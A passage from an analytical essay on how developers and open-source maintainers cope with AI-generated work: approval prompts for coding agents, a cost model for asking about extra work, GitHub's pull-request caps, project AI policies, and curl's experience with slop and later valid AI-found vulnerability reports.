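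The study interprets this as habit under a growing workload. That is plausible, but a higher approval rate doesn't prove that the extra approvals were mistakes. Some reviewers may have learned which kinds of change an agent usually gets right.

*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code turn on automatic approval more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch the work and step in when it goes wrong, which may be a better use of their attention than answering each prompt. Little of this research concerns how developers decide on individual requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found no earlier study of that question for coding agents, and relied partly on research into Android permission prompts, which found that people paid limited attention to the prompts and often didn't understand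 them.

Most of these prompts are about whether an action is safe. An operator can approve forty harmless commands and still end up with a ten-file change he didn't want, because he was never asked whether he wanted extras such as a changelog. Preventing unrequested work can take far fewer questions. An agent could finish the job it was given and then offer tests, documentation and a changelog entry in one sentence. The operator is already looking at the result by then, so the offer hardly interrupts him.

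If he approves every proposal without reading it, all 90 unwanted artifacts still arrive, and he has also spent time clicking. If he reads badly and approves half of the unwanted proposals, he loses 244 minutes in the example, which is still much less than 960.

A gate can also suppress useful initiative. In the example, the lost artifact is valued at 84 minutes. If it had been the rare report that saves 40 hours of emergency work, the reviewer would have been better off without the gate. A single line may also fail to show why a strange-looking proposal matters. Operators can reduce this risk by exempting certain kinds of findings from the gate, as SQLite does for reproducible bugs.

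### When to ask and when to have a rule

An operator can require the agent to ask before doing a given kind of extra work, forbid that work, or let the agent do it without asking. The best choice depends mainly on how often he wants the result.

The next table uses the earlier times for large and small tasks. It assumes that reading a proposal takes a minute and that the reviewer approves 90% of the proposals he would want and about 7% of the others, as in the example.

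| Best policy | Large task | Small task |
|---|---|---|
| Forbid it | Wanted less than 3% of the time | Wanted less than 47% of the time |
| Ask first | 3% to 65% | 47% to 93% |
| Allow it without asking | More than 65% | More than 93% |

For large pieces of work, asking first is worthwhile until the operator would say yes about two times in three. Beyond that point, he loses more by wrongly refusing good work than he saves by stopping bad work. The same agent may therefore need to ask when it works on a stranger's project but not when it works through its operator's own task list.

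For small extras, asking is the best policy over a much narrower range, and it is never the best policy if the operator needs five minutes to read the proposal, answer it and get back to what he was doing. With these figures, he should forbid the extra if he wants it less than 83% of the time and otherwise allow it. An agent that stops to ask whether to write a summary file has already used more of the operator's time than the file could save, so it is better to settle the matter in the agent's standing instructions.

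## Limits and rules at the point of submission

Maintainers can't tell a stranger's agent which extras to leave out, as its operator can. But they can decide who may submit work to the project, how much they may submit at once and what they have to send with it.

### Restricting who may submit, and how much

In February 2026 GitHub described two settings for projects that want fewer pull requests. One lets only collaborators, the people a project has given access to its repository, open them. The other turns pull requests off entirely. Both take maintainers little time to use, but they block outsiders who have something useful to send. GitHub acknowledged that restrictions can be hardest on first-time contributors acting in good faith, and made the settings optional for that reason.

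On 17 June, GitHub added a milder control that lets maintainers cap how many pull requests a user without write access can have open at once in a repository. Someone who reaches the cap can't open another until one of their requests is merged or closed. Drafts don't count, and maintainers can exempt people they trust without giving them any other rights. Since 6 August, according to GitHub's *Set pull request limits at the organization level*, organisations can set one cap for all their repositories.

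Pull requests that an agent opens count towards the user's cap. GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* argues that a cap makes contributors choose their best work before a maintainer sees any of it. That is plausible, but the article gives no queue lengths or review times from before and after the cap. It supports the claim with quotations from three maintainers, which GitHub chose to promote its own feature. Nicholas Tindle of AutoGPT says the cap has made his team want to review again, and he expects it to help with the backlog. Mike McQuaid of Homebrew, which installs software on Macs, says it keeps requests at a level the project can cope with. Vincent Koc of the agent project OpenClaw is glad not to have to rely on home-made bots.

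The 1,786 requests labelled as slop in the study by Raskin and colleagues came from 1,074 accounts. Even if every project had allowed only one open request per person, each account could still have sent its first, so by a rough estimate at least 60% would have arrived. The true share would probably be higher, because maintainers usually closed such requests quickly, and each closure frees the sender to open another. A cap works best against someone who opens ten requests in an afternoon and does little about a hundred people who open one each. GitHub admits that a cap does nothing about someone who sends requests to hundreds of different repositories, and the company is still looking for a way to catch such cases.

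In February GitHub also planned to let maintainers delete bad requests. It later chose archiving, which hides a request from the main list but still lets administrators open it. Some organisations cannot delete records for legal reasons, and many maintainers want to keep the context. Archiving was still "shipping soon" when GitHub described it. Somebody has to judge a request before archiving it, so the feature can spare only other people from reading it.

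### Projects that stopped taking outside code

The drawing tool tldraw went further, before GitHub offered these settings. In January 2026 its creator, Steve Ruiz, announced that the project would automatically close all pull requests from outsiders because so many were poor AI-generated work. In *Stay away from my trash!*, Ruiz (2026) writes that he expected to have to defend the decision, but most people supported it. Many of them wanted to discuss how to recognise AI-written code, which Ruiz thought missed the point, since he writes code with AI himself and the project already accepts such code.

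An outsider's code is worth less to a team that can have its own agent write the same change. But the outsider may know something the team doesn't, such as how to trigger a bug, so tldraw keeps its issues open. According to tldraw's *Contributing*, people who think example code would help can put it in their own copy of the project and link to it from an issue. The team can then look at the code if it wants to, without having to accept or refuse it.

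AlternativeTo's *tldraw pauses external contributions* described the policy as a temporary measure until GitHub provided better control over who can contribute. GitHub announced its first such settings within weeks, but the newsletter Latent Space reports that Ruiz reaffirmed the policy five months after announcing it. Latent Space also describes treating incoming requests as leads to follow up rather than as work that a maintainer is obliged to review.

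Other projects exclude only newcomers. Maintainers of the note-taking program Joplin close newcomers' pull requests without review because they lack the capacity, according to *Pull requests from new contributors are temporarily paused*. Someone who had contributed for a year had to ask whether he was still welcome. Another user objected that unfinished requests had been useful to him even when nobody had time to merge them, because he could copy them into his own version of a program. A maintainer who closes everything unread saves the most time but unknowingly loses good work.

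Godot Engine (2026), a game engine project, made a narrower rule that anyone with three or fewer merged pull requests needs permission before adding a feature or substantially reorganising code. Newcomers can still fix bugs and improve documentation, so they can learn the code through changes that take less time to review. The rule is easy to enforce because GitHub shows how many of a person's pull requests a project has merged. Godot also bans autonomous agents, but compliance with that ban is much harder to check.

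### What written AI policies require

More projects try to set conditions on contributions than stop accepting them. In *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop*, Hora and Robbes (2026) looked for rules on AI in 1,000 of the most popular active repositories on GitHub. They searched contribution guides for terms such as "LLM" and "AI agents", read the matches to remove false positives, and added files such as AI_POLICY.md. They found policies in 118 repositories.

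| What the policy does | Repositories | Share of the 118 |
|---|---|---|
| Welcomes AI-assisted work | 60 | 51% |
| Permits it without encouraging it | 32 | 27% |
| Discourages or forbids it | 26 | 22% |
| Requires disclosure | 60 | 51% |
| Requires human involvement | 88 | 74% |

The count of 118 is a minimum, because the search may have missed policies that projects keep elsewhere. In the Linux Foundation's survey, reported by Help Net Security, about a third of projects had a formal policy that allowed AI and a tenth had a ban. Those figures may be too high for projects in general, because people who answer a survey about AI probably come from projects that have thought about it.

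The disclosure figure may be slightly too high. Hora and Robbes list Electron, a toolkit for desktop programs, among the projects that require disclosure, but its policy only encourages it. Four projects explicitly don't require disclosure. ClickHouse's developers, for example, who make a database, regard AI as an ordinary tool, like a keyboard. Other policies require disclosure only if AI wrote a "significant" or "substantial" part, so the sender has to decide what that means.

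*We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (2026) examined 281 policies and found that about 83% permitted or encouraged AI in code contributions, while 15% forbade it. Two thirds required a high level of human involvement, such as reviewing and testing the code or answering questions about it. Only 43% made somebody accountable for the result. This gap is surprising because a person who reviews a change before sending it may still be unwilling to repair it later.

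Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, identify several reasons for these rules: protecting maintainers' attention, keeping someone accountable, keeping reviews meaningful, addressing legal and quality concerns, and preserving ways for newcomers to learn. The maintainers of Immich, a photo-library project, give the first reason. They ask people not to send generated code because it tends to need a lot of back-and-forth, which they consider a poor use of their time.

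There is less evidence on what happens after a project adopts a policy. Rahman and colleagues summarise a study by Chen and others, which associated explicit policies with more disclosure of AI use, richer interaction during review and differences in code quality. More disclosure is unsurprising where policies ask for it. Richer interaction is harder to interpret, because a longer discussion may improve a change but also takes more of the reviewer's time. The association can't show that policies caused any of these differences, since projects that write policies may already have been reviewing more carefully.

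### Declarations and evidence

A policy is easy to write, but contributors can ignore it without consequence. A maintainer can enforce a rule only if he can tell whether someone has broken it, which is much easier for some rules than for others. The examples below come from Hora and Robbes, Raskin and colleagues, and GitHub's security programme.

| Requirement | Example | How the recipient can check it |
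|---|---|---|
| Declare any use of AI | pandas | Rely on the sender's honesty or guess |
| Write the description yourself | typescript-eslint | Guess from the style |
| Use no AI in a first contribution | Transformers | See that it is the first, then guess |
| Be able to explain every line | Docusaurus | Ask, and judge the answer |
| Demonstrate that the attack works | GitHub's bug bounty | Run the demonstration |

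Disclosure works when senders want to cooperate. Reviewers then know to look for the mistakes that AI tends to make, and they have an uncontroversial reason to close a request whose author concealed something. But disclosure can also count against senders, which gives them a reason to keep quiet. Reviewers in Rahman and colleagues' survey were less willing to accept AI-written changes without further explanation. About one in five contributors in the Linux Foundation's survey never mention AI, and only 13.9% of the requests labelled as slop disclosed it at the start.

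The last figure doesn't measure how well disclosure rules work, because some of those projects had no such rule and maintainers may be less likely to call a request slop when its AI use is disclosed. The curl project provides more direct evidence. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, added a field to the security report form requiring people to declare whether they had used AI. According to the Linux news site LWN, this worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting AI use. He also tried banning offenders, who could open a new account the next day, and shaming them publicly, which helped a little.

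Requiring evidence doesn't depend on the sender's honesty in the same way. GitHub now requires a working proof of concept with every report to its own bug bounty, a demonstration that someone can exploit the flaw to do real harm. A person who has only a chatbot's account of an imaginary flaw can't produce one. Researchers who use AI must validate its findings before submitting them. Help Net Security reports that GitHub also closes reports in categories it has already ruled out, which may lower even a dishonest sender's standing on HackerOne, a platform that many organisations use to receive security reports.

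Requiring a demonstration moves work from the recipient to the sender, who has to build it whether or not the report succeeds. Good researchers usually build one anyway. GitHub's *Raising the bar* promises them faster responses as the queue shrinks, though this is still a prediction. The rule could exclude someone who notices a real weakness but lacks the skill to exploit it. The recipient still has to run unfamiliar code somewhere safe and decide whether the behaviour it shows matters.

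### How the junk reports to curl stopped

The curl project has tried a series of measures, and its record is the best documented. It began paying for security reports in April 2019. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, Stenberg credits the programme with 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, for which it paid over $100,000. He considered it a success for most of its run.

Junk reports overwhelmed it during 2025. The summary of a talk by Stenberg, in *Don't Insert Crazy! On cURL and AI Slop*, mentions reports that named nonexistent functions or raised false alarms about ordinary ones, and puts the signal-to-noise ratio at less than one in twenty. Some good reports arrived by the same route, though. In one weekly email, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025*, wrote that AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

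Two weeks later, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 27, 2025*, complained that AI made nearly every report longer than necessary, with one running to 736 lines. In January, seven reports came in within sixteen hours, according to Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026*. Working through them took a good while. Some described real bugs, but none was a vulnerability.

The project stopped paying bounties at the end of that month. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's explanation that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to find or make up problems. The project also began requiring reports to go through GitHub. Stenberg soon regretted the move to GitHub because it emailed out whole reports and had no way to publish invalid ones, label slop, or let the security team comment privately. On 1 March the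 project returned to HackerOne, still without paying bounties.

Stenberg (2026) writes in *High-Quality Chaos* that he saw more and better reports from then on. In April he declared the slop problem over. According to Help Net Security, the share of reports confirmed as vulnerabilities had risen above its 2024 level, before the flood of slop.

His emails give counts for a few individual weeks, the last of them from Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] April 11, 2026*.

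| Date of email | Reports | Confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 13 December 2025 | 6 | 1 |
| 27 December 2025 | 9 | 1 |
| 16 January 2026 | 7 (in sixteen hours) | 0 |
| 11 April 2026 | 7 | 1 |

These numbers are far too small to show a trend, but they help explain what Stenberg meant by quality. Two of the six reports in the first December email were plainly slop. In April the project still rejected most of that week's claims, but those tended to describe ordinary bugs or unclear documentation, which a project can at least fix.

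### Rewards, rules or better tools

Ending the bounty may have stopped the slop, and there is some evidence for this. Stenberg noticed in February that the flow of reports had largely dried up. The project had changed its reporting channel at the same time, so he wondered whether the people sending slop hadn't found the new address yet. But the slop didn't return when the project went back to HackerOne, so the change of address is a poor explanation.

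Ending the bounty can't explain the large increase in good reports. When someone asked what he had changed, Stenberg replied under his username, bagder, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The December reports fit this, since AI tools were already finding real flaws in curl while the bounty was still running. The new reporters also don't seem to have come for the money. In March, Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] March 13, 2026* noted that none of them had questioned the lack of a reward.

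But better tools don't fully explain why the junk reports vanished. GitHub kept its bounty, and in May its team was still getting large numbers of reports that demonstrated no real danger, although the senders had access to the same tools as everyone else. This is only weak evidence, because GitHub is a different kind of target. Most likely, better tools produced the good reports, and ending the payments kept away many people who would have sent bad ones. The rules seem to have contributed least. To separate the two main causes, a project would have to bring back its bounty and count the reports that arrived, which curl's maintainers have little reason to do.

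### When the reports are good

Good reports also proved hard to handle. Willison (2026) quotes Stenberg as saying that by May he was getting more than one a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. He was working more than ever, and his wife had voiced concern about his hours. A maintainer can close slop once he recognises it, but when a report is correct, someone has to fix the flaw, find out which versions it affects, write a public advisory and register a CVE. By mid-November the project had confirmed 81 vulnerabilities in 2026, nearly as many as its bounty had produced in almost seven years.

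Refusing a report can also be time-consuming. One person wanted a CVE for a flaw that depended on a web address starting with a dot, which the internet's naming system doesn't allow. The project fixed the bug in December 2025 but considered the danger negligible. The reporter appealed to MITRE, the organisation that oversees CVEs, which asked the project for its reasons in February, May and June. Stenberg sent almost the same answer each time, and MITRE eventually agreed with him. He believes this appeals process means the project can't simply ignore minor vulnerabilities.

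In July 2026 the curl project accepted security reports only from customers with paid support contracts. This gave the maintainers a rest, but it exposed curl's users to the risk that a serious flaw would go unreported for a month. Such a flaw did turn up in September, when a researcher at Anthropic reported one of the worst vulnerabilities in curl for a long time. In rare conditions, it allowed a malicious server to run its own code on a user's computer. Her report included everything needed to reproduce the attack. The maintainers confirmed it within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks.

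Since 26 October the project has handled vulnerabilities of low and medium severity in public. As Stenberg explains in *Scrutinize our assessments*, a maintainer labels each new report for assessment, anyone may comment on whether the danger is real, and the label then changes to show the verdict. Over 90% of reports in recent years were below high severity, so most reports are now public. Other people can also spot duplicates, check a proposed fix or help write the advisory.

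Stenberg hopes this will spread the work across more people, though he doesn't claim that it reduces the work per report. It is too early to tell how many outsiders will help. It also lets attackers read about a weakness before users have the fixed version, a risk he accepts on the grounds that the public cases aren't terrible ones.

He has also published advice on what to send. A report should open with a few sentences in the reporter's own words, because anyone who can't write them doesn't understand the flaw well enough yet. It should also contain a script that triggers the problem, a proposed fix and the earliest affected version. If the reporter leaves these out, the maintainers have to produce most of them, since they turn the script into a permanent test and the advisory has to list the affected versions. Even a fix that is only 80% right saves them time.

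### Checks that the sender pays for

A company that finds flaws in bulk can pay to have them checked before it reports them. Anthropic uses its Claude models to search open-source software for vulnerabilities and pays outside security firms to review the findings. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a reviewer reproduces the flaw, reassesses its severity, checks whether a fix already exists, and then writes a report for the maintainers.

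By May, the reviewers had examined 1,752 findings that the model had rated high or critical in severity. About 91% were real, but only 62% deserved that rating. Without the review, maintainers would have received hundreds of urgent warnings about problems that could wait.

Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals. These are the figures for 2 November.

| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates from the models | 37,966 |
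| Reviewed by outside firms | 6,376 |
| Judged valid in that review | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers after review | 1,862 |
| Reported to maintainers directly | 3,225 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The firms had reviewed about one candidate in six, and Anthropic says this human step limits the pace. The limit keeps maintainers from receiving too many reports at once, but it also delays telling them about real flaws. Even so, some maintainers had asked the company to slow down because they needed more time to write fixes.

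About 63% of the findings that reached maintainers had not been independently checked. In May, Anthropic said that it sent unchecked findings when maintainers asked for them. In November, it gave such requests as only one of the reasons and warned that the unchecked findings may include false positives. Of the reviewed findings, 94% proved valid, but this doesn't show that the unchecked ones are equally reliable, because the firms prioritised the most serious cases.

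"Valid" here also covers real bugs that someone had already reported and ones that the maintainers are unlikely to fix. The sender's checks missed some duplicates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that several totals fell between October and November because many of the reported findings turned out to duplicate the company's own.

A curl maintainer signed the project up for Anthropic's scanning service, and on 5 November the project directly received an email announcing 45 vulnerabilities. The attached files contained a report and a way to reproduce the problem for each finding, and often a proposed fix. Stenberg's *curl on OSS-Scanner* gives the maintainers' verdicts on the findings.

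| Verdict | Findings |
|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all of low severity | 5 |
| Ordinary bug | 36 |
| Not a bug | 3 |
| Completely wrong | 1 |

Of the 45 findings, 41 (91%) identified something worth fixing. Only 11% counted as vulnerabilities, although the project had recently raised its standard for what counts as one. Reproducing a problem shows that it exists, but not that any user will run into it, and Stenberg notes that many of these bugs were theoretical. He thought the reports were good but much too long, with far too many bugs labelled as vulnerabilities.

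The maintainers had asked for this work, but they still had to sort it. Stenberg entered the 45 reports into the public tracker himself, over several days, so that his colleagues wouldn't get them all at once. A few of the proposed fixes were nearly right, but more often somebody had to read the long report and write a new fix. Eleven of the bugs were still open when he published the results. He thought it would be reasonable to reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.
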